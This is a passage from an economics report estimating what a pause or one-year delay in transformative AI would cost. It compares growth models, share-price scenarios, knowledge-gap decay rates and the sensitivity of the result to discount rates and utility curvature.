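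| 12% | 0.4 years of GDP | 0.2 to 2.3 |

At 8 percent, each month is worth about 5 percent of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States.

That overstates the cost of delaying AI alone. Sytsma replaces each year's output, from just before the takeoff onwards, with the next year's, rather than rerunning the model with a different starting date. This moves the whole economy forward, so the result includes the loss of ordinary growth as well as the loss of AI's acceleration. The same method would give a cost of about 0.2 years of GDP, at the 8 percent discount rate, for an economy that grew by a steady 2 percent with no AI. Subtracting this from the median leaves about 0.4 years of GDP, or five months of output, for the acceleration.

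RAND's results are mostly far below the six and a half years in the worldwide version of Latham-Proença's case. Even at a discount rate of 5 percent, fewer than one run in twenty gives a value that high. Slower growth explains much of the difference, since RAND's median growth rate with agents is 4.6 percent and its simulations stop in 2045. The model also assumes that agents are safe and that displaced workers find other work without disruption, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

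### Can GATE simulate a delay?

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model that anyone can run online. In it, investment in chips and better algorithms allows AI to do more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. During the transition, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year.

Epoch AI reports no comparison of output with and without a one-year cap on training runs, either in the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), or in the announcement. The model could in principle provide one, because *GATE* lets users cap the size of training runs or tax computing hardware. Subtracting output in the capped run from output in the uncapped run would give an estimate of the cost of the delay.

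The result would cover only part of the loss. GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, so it omits the output normally lost when a pause in research stops that progress. The model also has a single planner who makes all investment decisions and, in the basic version, knows how automation will unfold. A planner who saw a cap coming could build up chips in advance and catch up quickly afterwards, which real companies might not do.

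The model's starting point is also unrealistic. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI. Epoch AI puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. A limit on computing would probably hold back the model's economy far more than the real one.

The effect of a one-year delay might also be too small for the model to estimate reliably. In the guide to the online version, Epoch AI warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns, and that the software sometimes fails to find the best investment plan. Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results jump. Subtracting the results of one run from those of another would remove any error they share, but if the software made a different mistake in each, the difference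 could be mostly error.

### What a pause might do to share prices

*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), by the investor Peter McCluskey, estimates the financial effects of a scenario in which an international agency restricts the most powerful data centres from the start of 2028 until 2030. In this scenario, AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed, and other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent because regulators can't perfectly separate harmless research from the research they want to stop.

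Yearly revenue from AI grows from $930 billion in 2027 to about $200 trillion in 2040 without the pause, but reaches only $26 trillion with it. The lost revenue has a present value of $112 trillion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8 percent, a loss of about $20 trillion in market value. A year later the loss is 17.6 percent.

These figures can't be halved to get the cost of one year, because the length of the pause hardly matters. A one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5 percent and a four-year pause by 29.6 percent. The main reason is that Bayesian Investor expects regulation to continue after the pause and to halve the speed of AI progress.

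Before discounting, the revenue lost to the pause comes to $543 trillion by 2040. If the pause had only moved the revenue path back by two years, the loss would have been $342 trillion. At least $200 trillion of the loss therefore comes from slower progress after 2030 rather than from the delay itself.

The scenario also assumes that, without a pause, GDP growth would rise to 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor chose this path mainly as a guess at what investors will believe in 2028. That is sensible for predicting share prices, which depend on beliefs, but lost output depends on how fast the economy would actually have grown. If investors expected 30 percent growth and the economy was really going to grow at 5 percent, a pause would make share prices crash even though little output would be lost.

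### Market value, output and wellbeing

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect. They leave out wages and most of what customers gain. If AI halves the cost of legal advice and competition passes the whole saving on to clients, clients are better off but AI companies may earn very little. Profits can also rise because one company takes business from another, with no gain in total output.

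Bayesian Investor predicts interest rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent without any regulation. Lower rates make future profits worth more today, so they support other companies' share prices even if those companies produce nothing extra.

Revenue also differs from output. A chip maker sells to a cloud company, which rents computing power to an AI laboratory, which sells a service to a law firm. Total revenue includes every sale in full, while GDP includes only the value added at each step. Some AI revenue also replaces spending on human work, so losing it doesn't reduce output by the same amount.

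Wellbeing depends on who receives income as well as on how much there is. By Coefficient Giving's method, an extra $100 is worth nearly CG$1,200 if it goes to someone who earns $4,200 a year, but CG$50 to someone who earns $100,000. A fall in share prices mostly hurts people who own shares, so a $20 trillion fall in the stock market would reduce wellbeing much less than a $20 trillion fall in poor countries' income.

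The table sets out what each calculation measures.

| Source | What is late or missing | Who bears the loss | Period | Result and unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latham-Proença | AI and robots in production, 10 years late | People in low- and middle-income countries outside China | 25 years from the start of the takeoff | $1.25 quadrillion of discounted income; CG$6.14 quadrillion of wellbeing |
| Coefficient Giving | The tenth year of that delay | The same people | The same 25 years | $42.6 trillion of discounted income |
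| Sytsma, tools and agents | AI agents, permanently | An advanced economy like the United States | 2025–2045 | 3.8 percentage points of GDP growth a year |
| Sytsma, takeoff date | The multiplication of agents, by 1 year | The same economy | From just before the takeoff to 2045 | 0.6 years of GDP, ordinary growth included |
| Epoch AI, GATE | Nothing in the published results | The world economy | About a decade of automation | Growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average; no figure for delay |
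| Bayesian Investor | Most AI progress for 2 years, then half of it | AI companies and shareholders | 2028–2040 | $112 trillion of discounted revenue; 27.8% off the S&P 500 |

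## Is the lost income ever made up, and how soon is the loss felt?

After a delay ends, the economy may stay permanently behind where it would have been without the delay, catch up over some decades, or fall further behind every year. The outcome depends mostly on what drives growth afterwards. A small income gap that never closes can cost more in total than a large one that closes soon.

Clancy compares a brief burst of progress to a runner who sprints for a moment, then returns to the old pace but stays ahead. A pause has the opposite effect, so if growth then returns only to its old rate, income stays permanently below what it would have been without the pause.

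In the ideas production function, the income gap caused by a delay never closes if φ is exactly 1, or if research spending rises and falls with income and λ equals 1 − φ. In the second case, a poorer society does less research, by just enough to stop it from catching up. Clancy meets part of that condition by assuming that science receives a constant share of income. But the evidence favours a φ below 1, and λ is probably closer to a third of 1 − φ than equal to it. With those values, the gap closes slowly.

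### How a gap in knowledge closes

Dividing the ideas production function by A^φ and multiplying by 1 − φ gives

d(A^(1−φ))/dt = (1 − φ) × δ × R^λ

The stock of knowledge, A, has dropped out of the right-hand side, so for any phi below 1, A^(1−φ) is a running total of all the research people have ever done. A pause removes one year's contribution. If research effort then returns to the level it would have had anyway, each later year adds the same amount with or without the pause, and the absolute gap in A^(1−φ) never changes. Meanwhile the total keeps growing, at 1 − φ times the growth rate of knowledge, g. The fixed gap becomes a smaller and smaller part of it. For small gaps in log points,

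gap after t years = first gap × e^(−(1 − φ) × g × t)

With a phi of −2 and growth of 1 percent, a year without any discoveries leaves knowledge 1 log point behind. The gap then shrinks by 3 percent a year, to 0.5 log points after 23 years and 0.05 after a century. It shrinks because the economy that paused still has easier discoveries left to make, so the same researchers make slightly faster progress, 1.03 percent in the first year after the pause instead of 1 percent.

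The total loss is then finite even without discounting. With logarithmic utility, the loss from a pause of D years is D/(1 − φ) units of wellbeing per person. For a one-year pause, this is a third of a unit, or about a sixth of a healthy year of life at today's income.

This assumes that research effort returns to its old path. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, if research budgets shrink along with income, the gap closes at 2 percent a year and takes 35 years to halve. The speed of recovery also depends on growth in research effort. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, growth would fade on both paths, and the gap would take 33 years to halve and another 67 to halve again.

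### How good is the figure of 23 years?

The value φ = −2 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) and depends on assuming that λ = 1. The data determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is about one third.

The ratio still limits how fast the gap can close. On a steady path, (1 − φ) × g equals λ times the growth rate of research effort. A ratio of one third and growth of 1 percent imply that effort grows by 3 percent a year. If λ is no higher than 1, the gap can't close faster than 3 percent a year, so its half-life is at least 23 years. A lower λ makes the half-life longer, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort.

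Other estimates of phi are much higher. A second meta-analysis found that a growing stock of ideas makes further discovery only slightly harder, which suggests a phi not far below 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates ranging from 0.02 to 1.44. The next table shows what these values imply for a loss of knowledge when g is 1 percent.

| Phi | Where it comes from | Change in the gap | Time |
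|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Ratio of one third, λ of 1 | Shrinks 3% a year | Halves in 23 years |
| −1.25 | Same ratio, λ of 0.75 | Shrinks 2.25% a year | Halves in 31 years |
| −0.5 | Same ratio, λ of 0.5 | Shrinks 1.5% a year | Halves in 46 years |
| 0.02 | Lowest of the earlier studies | Shrinks 0.98% a year | Halves in 71 years |
| 1 | Fully endogenous growth | None | Never halves |
| 1.44 | Highest of the earlier studies | Widens 0.44% a year | Doubles in 158 years |

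Many studies with high values measure ideas by counting patents, which are a weak guide to income because patent counts also change with patent law. Productivity is more relevant, but economists have to infer it from a model, and their estimates depend on how the model treats schooling or badly allocated resources. Erdil and colleagues also find that the data often can't show that any measure of research effort predicts progress better than ignoring research altogether. For income, a half-life of 30 to 50 years seems a more reasonable central guess than 23 years, though it could be much longer.

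How quickly a gap closes depends as much on the growth rate as on phi. A gap in chip technology would close at 7 percent a year and halve in ten years, because chip density grew by 35 percent a year. The phi for chips, about 0.8, would by itself suggest a very persistent gap.

For AI-driven growth, the formula implies that a gap would halve in 1.3 years if science alone produced growth of 18 percent, phi were −2 and research effort returned at once to its old schedule. Such a quick return would be very hard to achieve, because the 18 percent comes from an economy that reinvests its output in machines. An economy that starts a year late has fewer machines, so it has less output to reinvest. In that model, the gap of 16 log points never closes.

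### If growth keeps accelerating

Once machines do enough of the research, the growth rate can rise in proportion to its own square. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* derives the resulting path:

g(t) = g(0) / (1 − κ × g(0) × t)

κ measures how strongly growth speeds up later growth. Growth becomes infinite after 1/(κ × g(0)) years, where g(0) is the initial growth rate. With a κ of 1 and initial growth of 5 percent a year, that takes 20 years. The table compares this path with one where all growth stops for the first year and then follows the same course a year late.

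| Year | Growth without the stop | Income without the stop | Income with the stop | Gap in log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2 times today's | 1.8 times | 10 |
| 15 | 20% | 4 times | 3.3 times | 18 |
| 18 | 50% | 10 times | 6.7 times | 41 |
| 19 | 100% | 20 times | 10 times | 69 |

A one-year delay lowers income by about 5 log points at the start and by half in year 19. In year 20, the gap between income with and without the delay becomes infinite.

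Some physical limit would take over before then. In the same paper, energy eventually restricts how fast computing can grow, and the growth of ideas falls to 3.24 percent a year with the default values. If the energy supply grows on the same schedule despite the delay, and the late economy eventually has as much computing and as many AI systems as it would have had without the delay, the decay formula applies again. With the paper's phi of 0.5, the gap would shrink by 1.6 percent a year and halve in 43 years. The loss could then fade even after an explosive start, but people would first live through a period with an enormous gap.

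### If income has a ceiling

If income can rise at most a thousandfold, an economy that delays transformative AI still reaches that ceiling, though later, and from then on nobody is poorer because of the delay.

When the whole path moves back by D years, people get D extra years at today's income and D fewer at the ceiling. Without discounting, the loss per person is

D × (wellbeing at the ceiling − wellbeing today)

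With logarithmic utility, a thousandfold rise in income is worth ln(1000), or about 6.9 units. Each person therefore loses 6.9 units from a one-year delay, about as much as three and a half healthy years at today's income are worth. The speed of the rise doesn't change this total, because a slower rise makes the gap between the delayed and undelayed paths smaller but longer-lasting.

If only AI is delayed, ordinary growth during the wait offsets part of the lost income. With growth of 2 percent before AI and 18 percent after it, and AI due in three years, the income gap stays at 16 log points for about 37 years and then closes within a year. Added up over time, the gap comes to 6.1 units.

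The philosopher Ord derives the same rule for humanity as a whole in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Moving progress forward by a short time is worth roughly that time multiplied by the difference between the value of a year at the end of history and the value of a year now. A delay of the same length loses roughly that amount. The loss is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless its final year would be more valuable in the longer future.

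Ord distinguishes a delay from a slow-down, in which every later step takes longer. A permanent slow-down of 1 percent puts progress one year behind after a century and ten years behind after a millennium, so its cost does grow with the length of the future. In Bayesian Investor's scenario, a pause leaves behind rules that halve the speed of later progress, so it is partly a slow-down.

Ord's rule also depends on what ends humanity. If the end date is fixed, for example by the sun burning out, a delay replaces a very good year with one like today's. But if a future invention causes the end, the delay postpones that too, so people lose nothing and gain an extra year at today's level, worth 2 units per person on Clancy's scale. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares hurrying towards such an end to skipping a good early track on an album, which gets the listener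 to the best songs sooner but means hearing one fewer. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. Economists usually avoid the question by assuming that growth goes on forever.

### Four futures after the takeoff

In the Coefficient Giving post on poorer countries, Latham-Proença describes four ways history could continue after an AI takeoff. These scenarios concern countries that adopt AI late, but three of them apply directly to a world where everyone gets it late.

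| Future | Growth after the takeoff | Gap left by a one-year AI delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Stays at 18% | Stays at 16 log points |
| Fade | Returns to about 2% | Closes once the late economy has had its boost too |
| Singularity | Keeps rising | Widens without limit |
| Convergence | Faster in the late economy | Closes while growth is still high |

If the faster growth fades, the loss is calculated as it is with an income ceiling. The delayed economy receives the same total boost to log income D years later, so the undiscounted loss is D times that boost. If growth ran at 18 percent for ten years and then returned to 2 percent, the boost would be 160 log points and the loss from a one-year delay would be 1.6 units per person. The loss is far smaller in a weak-link economy. If unlimited cognitive work raises income by only 19 percent, as Jones and Tonetti's preferred value implies,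 the total loss from a one-year delay would be 0.17 units, a fortieth of the loss with the thousandfold ceiling.

Latham-Proença argues that the years before a recovery would still matter, because billions of people would spend them far poorer than they needed to be. Latham-Proença also thinks a singularity could either let whoever is ahead when it begins set the rules for everyone else, or make goods so plentiful that the initial gap stops mattering. Both outcomes concern differences between countries, which wouldn't change if a delay affected all countries equally.

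Convergence between countries is hard to apply to a worldwide delay. Poorer countries can grow faster than the leaders if they can copy ideas for free, though Latham-Proença doubts that this will be enough when the gains from AI depend on expensive machines. If the whole world delays, no country is ahead for the others to copy. The delayed economy can catch up with the path it would have followed only if something useful kept accumulating during the delay.

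### What accumulates during a pause?

Ord notes that if only some kinds of progress moved ahead, the others might soon hold them back. By the same logic, if one field pauses while the others continue, progress in that field should be easier when it resumes. During a pause on AI training, companies could still build chips and scientists could still work on robots, batteries and better algorithms, unless the rules covered those too.

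In *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, Guthmann asks how much growth in GDP and in AI capabilities the world would lose during a pause of one year, five years or longer. In this pause, everyone can download a model as good as today's best, and each year a team may update it with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power used to train it. Nobody seems to have answered the question with numbers.

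The estimates Jones cites for effective computing power allow a rough calculation. On a logarithmic scale, the fourfold yearly gain from chips makes up 60 percent of a year's progress and the 2.5-fold gain from algorithms makes up 40 percent. The calculation assumes that a laboratory can use everything that has accumulated as soon as a 12-month pause ends, and that AI capabilities depend only on effective computing power. The last column is based on growth of 18 percent with AI and 2 percent without it.

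| What continues during the pause | Progress kept | Effective delay | Forgone acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 12 months | 16 log points |
| Algorithms only | 40% | 7 months | 10 |
| Chips only | 60% | 5 months | 6 |
| Chips, and algorithms at half speed | 80% | 2 months | 3 |

These are the most favourable cases for catching up, and a real pause could make it harder. Companies buy chips because they expect to sell what the chips produce, so a pause would make some of those purchases unattractive. Researchers learn from each generation of models how to build the next, and they can't do that without new models. A laboratory that jumped straight to the size it would have reached without the pause might find problems that a smaller step would have revealed at less expense.

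Still, there is good reason to expect some recovery, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* weighs this advantage against the lost computing time for a developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date. If only hardware improves, no run should last longer than 3.6 years. The limit falls to 1.2 years if software improves too, and rising investment can reduce it to between six and ten months. A run that starts too early therefore produces a worse model than one that starts later. However, the calculation covers only single training runs, and progress in AI consists of many runs that build on one another.

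The catch-up also depends on how a pause ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, whether a limit suddenly expires or is reversed depends partly on what other countries are doing. After a sudden end, laboratories could use their stored-up chips at once. If regulators raised the limit step by step, the chips would stand partly idle and the effective delay would stay closer to the official one. Training that escapes the limit also shortens the delay. Regulators can monitor training runs above 10^26 operations far more easily than all those above 10^20, and any fixed threshold becomes harder to police as computing power spreads.

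If companies need years to reorganise around the models they already have, they would at first lose little from not having newer ones. Income would fall behind only when firms would have begun to use something that today's models can't do. Moll and Imas's long lags between capabilities and GDP would therefore make the cost of a short pause harder to see, and might reduce it, because firms would have used the wait to prepare. In a long pause, firms would run out of useful changes to make with existing models, and investors would be unlikely to pay for several years of unused chips. The effective delay would therefore probably be a larger share of a five-year pause than of a one-year pause.

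### How long before people feel it?

Clancy estimates that a lost year of science starts to lower incomes after 20 years for people in rich countries and after 74 years for the average person in the world. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a loss that starts in 20 years counts 67 percent as much as the same loss starting today, and one that starts in 74 years counts 23 percent as much.

The lag and the fade separately reduce the cost. The technology that reaches an average person in year 74 comes from the science of year 0, when the gap in knowledge was widest, and the gap in that person's income only begins to close after that technology arrives. The table gives the loss of wellbeing per person, again discounted at 2 percent, from a gap that starts at 1 log point.

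| When the loss begins | Gap is permanent | Gap closes at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.50 units | 0.20 units |
| After 20 years | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| After 74 years | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The most favourable combination costs less than a tenth as much as an immediate, permanent loss of the same size.

The 74-year lag applies only to the part of g1 that comes from faster science. Most of the loss from forgone acceleration arises because AI starts doing ordinary office and factory work a year later, and that work needs no new scientific discovery. The relevant lag for it is the time machines take to spread, which Latham-Proença puts at about ten years for poorer countries. Discounting over ten years at the same rate leaves 82 percent of the loss.

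An estimate could also count the lag twice. If it dates transformative AI from the year incomes begin to rise faster, that date already includes the wait for adoption, so the wait has to be added only when the date is the year a laboratory finishes the system.

### Would AI shorten the lags?

Evidence is mixed on whether the world's lag behind rich countries is shrinking. Clancy finds that average world income was 68 years behind American income in 1970 and 62 years behind in 2019, and that the lag in life expectancy fell from 50 years to 43. But the income lag behind Britain hardly changed, and the lag behind Germany grew from 47 to 52 years. Comin and Mestieri's work on individual technologies helps explain these mixed results. New inventions now reach a country sooner, but they may take longer to spread widely once there. Smartphones, though cheap and popular, took about 15 years to reach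 half of sub-Saharan Africa.

AI could help with one obstacle in poorer countries, the shortage of expertise. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a chemical plant in Nigeria that struggles for lack of chemical engineers, whose knowledge an AI system might supply. Latham-Proença hopes for this but doesn't expect it to outweigh expensive machines, low wages and unreliable electricity. Use of language models already lags in poorer countries, according to IMF research on Windows devices. A boom in rich countries could also draw investment away from poor ones and raise interest rates there.

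Rasmus Andersen suspects that AI might make the lag longer. The few countries that caught up in the past used low wages to enter export industries, then reinvested what they earned. If machines take over the low-wage work, countries can no longer catch up this way.

The first 20 years, between a discovery and a usable technology, look easier to shorten. An AI system can read the literature and propose applications much faster than an engineer. Clinical trials and factory construction would still take time, so AI will probably save more time in software than in medicine.

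Shorter lags would make a lost year of science more expensive. If the lag fell from 74 years to 37, the share of the loss that remains after discounting would rise from 23 to 48 percent. If AI shortened the lags, delaying it would also postpone the faster spread of every existing technology, but any estimate of g1 that includes faster adoption already includes that loss.

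## How far does the answer depend on discounting and on the value of extra income?

If AI would raise growth from 2 to 18 percent, a one-year delay leaves later incomes 16 log points lower. How much harm that does depends on the time discount rate, rho, and the curvature of utility, gamma. Rho sets how much a loss decades away counts relative to a loss today, and gamma sets how much an extra dollar matters to people already far richer than anyone is now.

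### From an income gap to a loss of wellbeing

Suppose the faster growth is about to begin. Consumption per person (the part of income that people spend on themselves) starts at 1. Without a delay, it grows at g1 a year and reaches e^(g1 × t) after t years. If it instead grows at g0 during a short delay of D years, consumption is lower by a fraction of about D × (g1 − g0) in every later year.

When consumption is c times today's level, an extra dollar does c^(−γ) times as much good as it would today. For people who are twice as rich, that is half as much good with a gamma of 1, a quarter with 2 and an eighth with 3. The loss then follows in four steps:

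1. The consumption lost in year t is D × (g1 − g0) × e^(g1 × t).
2. Each lost dollar matters less by a factor of e^(−γ × g1 × t), so the wellbeing lost that year is D × (g1 − g0) × e^(−(γ − 1) × g1 × t).
3. Discounting multiplies this by e^(−ρ × t).
4. Adding up all future years gives

loss = D × (g1 − g0) / (ρ + (γ − 1) × g1)

The result is in years of present consumption. A loss of one such year per person does as much harm as taking 1 percent of a year's consumption from each of 100 people today. With logarithmic utility (a gamma of 1), that loss also equals one unit on Clancy's scale, or half a healthy year of life.

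The same denominator appears in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), where it comes from adding up wellbeing along a path of constant growth. Jones uses it to study extinction risk rather than delay, and nobody seems to have published the figures below.

The formula assumes that both growth rates are constant, that growth jumps from one to the other, and that the income gap never closes. It is most accurate for short delays. For a one-year delay, with a rho of 2 percent and growth of 18 percent, the formula gives 8.0 with a gamma of 1 and 0.80 with a gamma of 2, while the exact answers are 7.9 and 0.78. For a ten-year delay and a gamma of 2, the formula gives 8.0 and the exact answer is 6.6.

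If the gap closes at a steady 3 percent a year, that 3 percent adds to rho, and the 8.0 falls to 3.2. If the acceleration is ten years away instead of imminent, the loss is 82 percent as large with a gamma of 1 and 67 percent as large with a gamma of 2.

The denominator must also be positive, or the sum has no finite value. If gamma is 1 or more, any positive rho makes it positive. With 18 percent growth and a rho of 2 percent, the sum is infinite if gamma is below about 0.89.

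### Curvature puts a ceiling on the loss

The table applies the formula to a one-year delay, with ordinary growth of 2 percent.

| Gamma | g1 = 18%, rho = 2% | g1 = 5%, rho = 2% | g1 = 18%, rho = 0.2% | g1 = 5%, rho = 0.2% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 80 | 15 | None |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.67 | 1.74 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.5 |

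With a gamma of 1, the loss is proportional to the increase in growth above the baseline. Growth of 18 percent is 16 points above the baseline and growth of 5 percent is 3 points above it, so the loss is 5.3 times as large at 18 percent. With a gamma of 2, it is less than twice as large. Raising g1 from 18 to 30 percent would increase the loss from 8.0 to 14 with a gamma of 1, but only from 0.80 to 0.88 with a gamma of 2.

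When gamma is above 1, the loss from a delay of D years can never exceed D/(γ − 1), however fast growth becomes, because wellbeing from consumption has an upper limit. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. Measured in units of that annual consumption, and with a gamma of 2, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 and a year at infinite consumption is worth 7. At worst, a one-year delay replaces a year at the limit with a year like the present, a loss of 1.

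The estimate that unlimited riches would improve a year of life by only a sixth counts only consumption. Jones points out that longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer, and considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A one-year delay in that improvement would give each person an extra 0.5 percent chance of dying. At Jones's value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, the extra risk costs $50,000, or 1.25 years of consumption. With a gamma of 2, the health loss would therefore be larger than the whole loss of income.

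How much rho matters also depends on gamma. With a gamma of 1, cutting rho from 2 percent to the 0.2 percent that Davidson uses makes the loss ten times as large, because rho is the entire denominator. With a gamma of 2 and 18 percent growth, the same cut raises the loss by only a tenth. People who disagree sharply about what we owe to distant generations could therefore still agree closely on the cost of a delay if they accept a gamma of 2.

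Curvature even affects whether delaying an acceleration costs more than losing a year of ordinary growth. In an economy that never accelerates, permanently losing one year of 2 percent growth costs 1.0 with a gamma of 1, 0.5 with a gamma of 2 and 0.33 with a gamma of 3 (again with a rho of 2 percent). Delaying an acceleration to 18 percent costs eight times as much as losing that ordinary year if gamma is 1, but only about a quarter more if gamma is 3. Delaying an acceleration to 5 percent costs less than losing the ordinary year if gamma is 2 or 3.

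### A sum in dollars may have no finite value

Many calculations leave out wellbeing and discount lost dollars at a fixed rate. When growth is faster than that rate, the total rises without limit as more years are included. At 18 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, each year adds more to the total than the year before, so the answer depends on how many years the analyst includes.

| Years counted | Lost dollars, discounted at 4% | Wellbeing, gamma 1 | Wellbeing, gamma 2 |
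|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 37 | 3.1 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1,250 | 5.1 | 0.80 |
| All | No finite value | 8.0 | 0.80 |

All figures are in years of present consumption, for a one-year delay and a rho of 2 percent. The estimate of $1.25 quadrillion for poorer countries stops after 25 years, and the table shows how much such a cutoff can matter. With 5 percent growth, the dollar sum also diverges, but slowly, reaching only 1.9 after 50 years and 5.2 after a century.

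If growth eventually slowed to less than 4 percent, the dollar total would be finite. The answer would then depend largely on when growth slowed, which is also unknown.

### Interest rates that rise with growth

The trouble comes from combining very fast growth with an interest rate from an ordinary economy. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the standard version of this idea, the Ramsey rule:

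r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the growth rate of consumption. With a rho of 1 percent and a gamma of 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

When growth is 18 percent and ρ is 2 percent, the rule gives an interest rate of 20 percent if γ is 1 and 38 percent if γ is 2. Discounting the lost dollars at those rates reproduces the two wellbeing columns of the table, because r − g1 equals ρ + (γ − 1) × g1, the denominator of the loss formula.

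A fixed discount rate of 4 percent suits an economy that grows by 2 percent a year if rho is 2 percent and gamma is 1. At 18 percent growth and the same rho, a 4 percent rate would imply a gamma of about 0.1. An extra dollar would then do about 60 percent as much good for people who had become a hundred times richer, compared with 1 percent if gamma were 1.

Chow and colleagues also test whether interest rates rise with growth. They use government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which avoids guessing what inflation investors expected. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on these bonds have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Growth forecasts from a survey covering 89 countries also rise and fall with interest rates. This evidence supports the direction of the rule, but it comes from economies that grew by a few percent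 a year.

Uncertainty about growth weakens the link between growth and interest rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In a simple model, it lowers the interest rate by half of gamma squared times the variance of growth. With a gamma of 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in yearly growth lowers a 38 percent rate by only 2 points. A standard deviation of 30 points lowers it by 18.

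When households are unequal, faster growth may not raise interest rates. In the model of *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households differ from one another, and AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2 to 11 percent. The interest rate on safe assets nevertheless falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The income lost to a delay is risky, so it shouldn't be discounted at the safe rate, which would make the total infinite. If that income carried the same risk as shares, the right rate would be at least 20 percent, and a one-year delay would cost about one year of present consumption or less.

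Chow and colleagues name two other exceptions. If AI keeps supplying new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable even to the very rich, so interest rates stay low even though a delay is extremely harmful. Interest rates also stay low if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In that case, growth that lifts everyone equally adds nothing to wellbeing, so a delay that affects everyone equally does no harm. We therefore could not tell from low interest rates during an AI boom whether waiting had done much harm.

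### What do we know about gamma?

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) ran the largest survey of specialists, reported in *Discounting disentangled*. They asked academics who had published on discounting to advise an imaginary international organisation about projects lasting more than a century. The 173 answers on gamma had a mean of 1.35 and a median of 1, and ranged from 0 to 5.

Evidence from behaviour suggests a somewhat higher value. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) combine four methods. One uses income tax, assuming that governments try to impose the same sacrifice on rich and poor. The others use data on insurance, on how people spread spending over time and on how they divide it between goods. The central estimate is 1.5, and the margin of error excludes 1, the value in official British guidance at the time.

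Raising gamma from 1 to 1.5 cuts the loss from 8.0 to 1.45. According to Chow and colleagues, economists who model saving usually choose values equivalent to a gamma between 0.5 and 5. At 18 percent growth, the loss is 0.2 with a gamma of 5 and infinite with a gamma of 0.5.

Part of the disagreement is about what gamma means. Drupp and colleagues note that it can describe how much people dislike risk, how evenly they want to spread consumption over their lives, or how much society dislikes inequality. Someone could reasonably choose a different number for each. The loss formula uses gamma to compare consumption across time, so an estimate from insurance is relevant only if the same number applies to both risk and time.

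Almost all the evidence also comes from today's incomes. Equitable Growth (2025), an American research organisation, describes a way to weight costs and benefits by income that holds the weights constant below about $14,000 and above about $140,000. Outside that range, academics know little about how much good an extra dollar does.

At 18 percent growth, an income of $50,000 passes $140,000 in less than six years. With a gamma of 1 and a rho of 2 percent, nearly nine tenths of the loss from a delay comes after that point, at incomes for which there is hardly any evidence, compared with only about a third with a gamma of 2. The very large losses in the first row of the table are therefore the least certain.

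New products are the best reason to suspect that estimates of gamma are too high for this purpose. Davidson imagines an American who earned $40,000 in 1990 choosing between two improvements. One is an income of $60,000 that buys only 1990 goods at 1990 prices. The other is the average income of 2020, also about $60,000 after inflation, with 2020 goods at 2020 prices. Davidson thinks the second is plausibly better because it comes with the internet and smartphones. If so, measured income leaves out some of technology's benefits. Very fast invention would presumably produce more such goods, and a delay would postpone them.

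Jones, however, finds a gamma of 1 or less unappealing because it justifies taking almost any risk of extinction for infinite consumption. This argument rests on what the value implies rather than on how people behave, but there isn't much behaviour to observe at incomes nobody has ever had.

### How much should distant years count?

Experts disagree even more about rho. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, the mean was 1.1 percent, the median 0.5 percent and the most common answer zero. About 38 percent of respondents chose 0.1 percent or less, in line with the utilitarian view that every generation's wellbeing counts equally. The highest answer was 8 percent.

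These differences can decide the result. At 18 percent growth, the survey's mean values of rho and gamma give a loss of 2.2 years of consumption from a one-year delay, while its median values give a loss of 32 years. The most common values, a rho of 0 and a gamma of 1, give no finite answer.

The climate model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the mean discount rate that economists recommended in an expert survey, then tests three alternatives, including the mean that philosophers suggested. An estimate of the cost of delay also needs testing with different discount rates, as well as different values of gamma.

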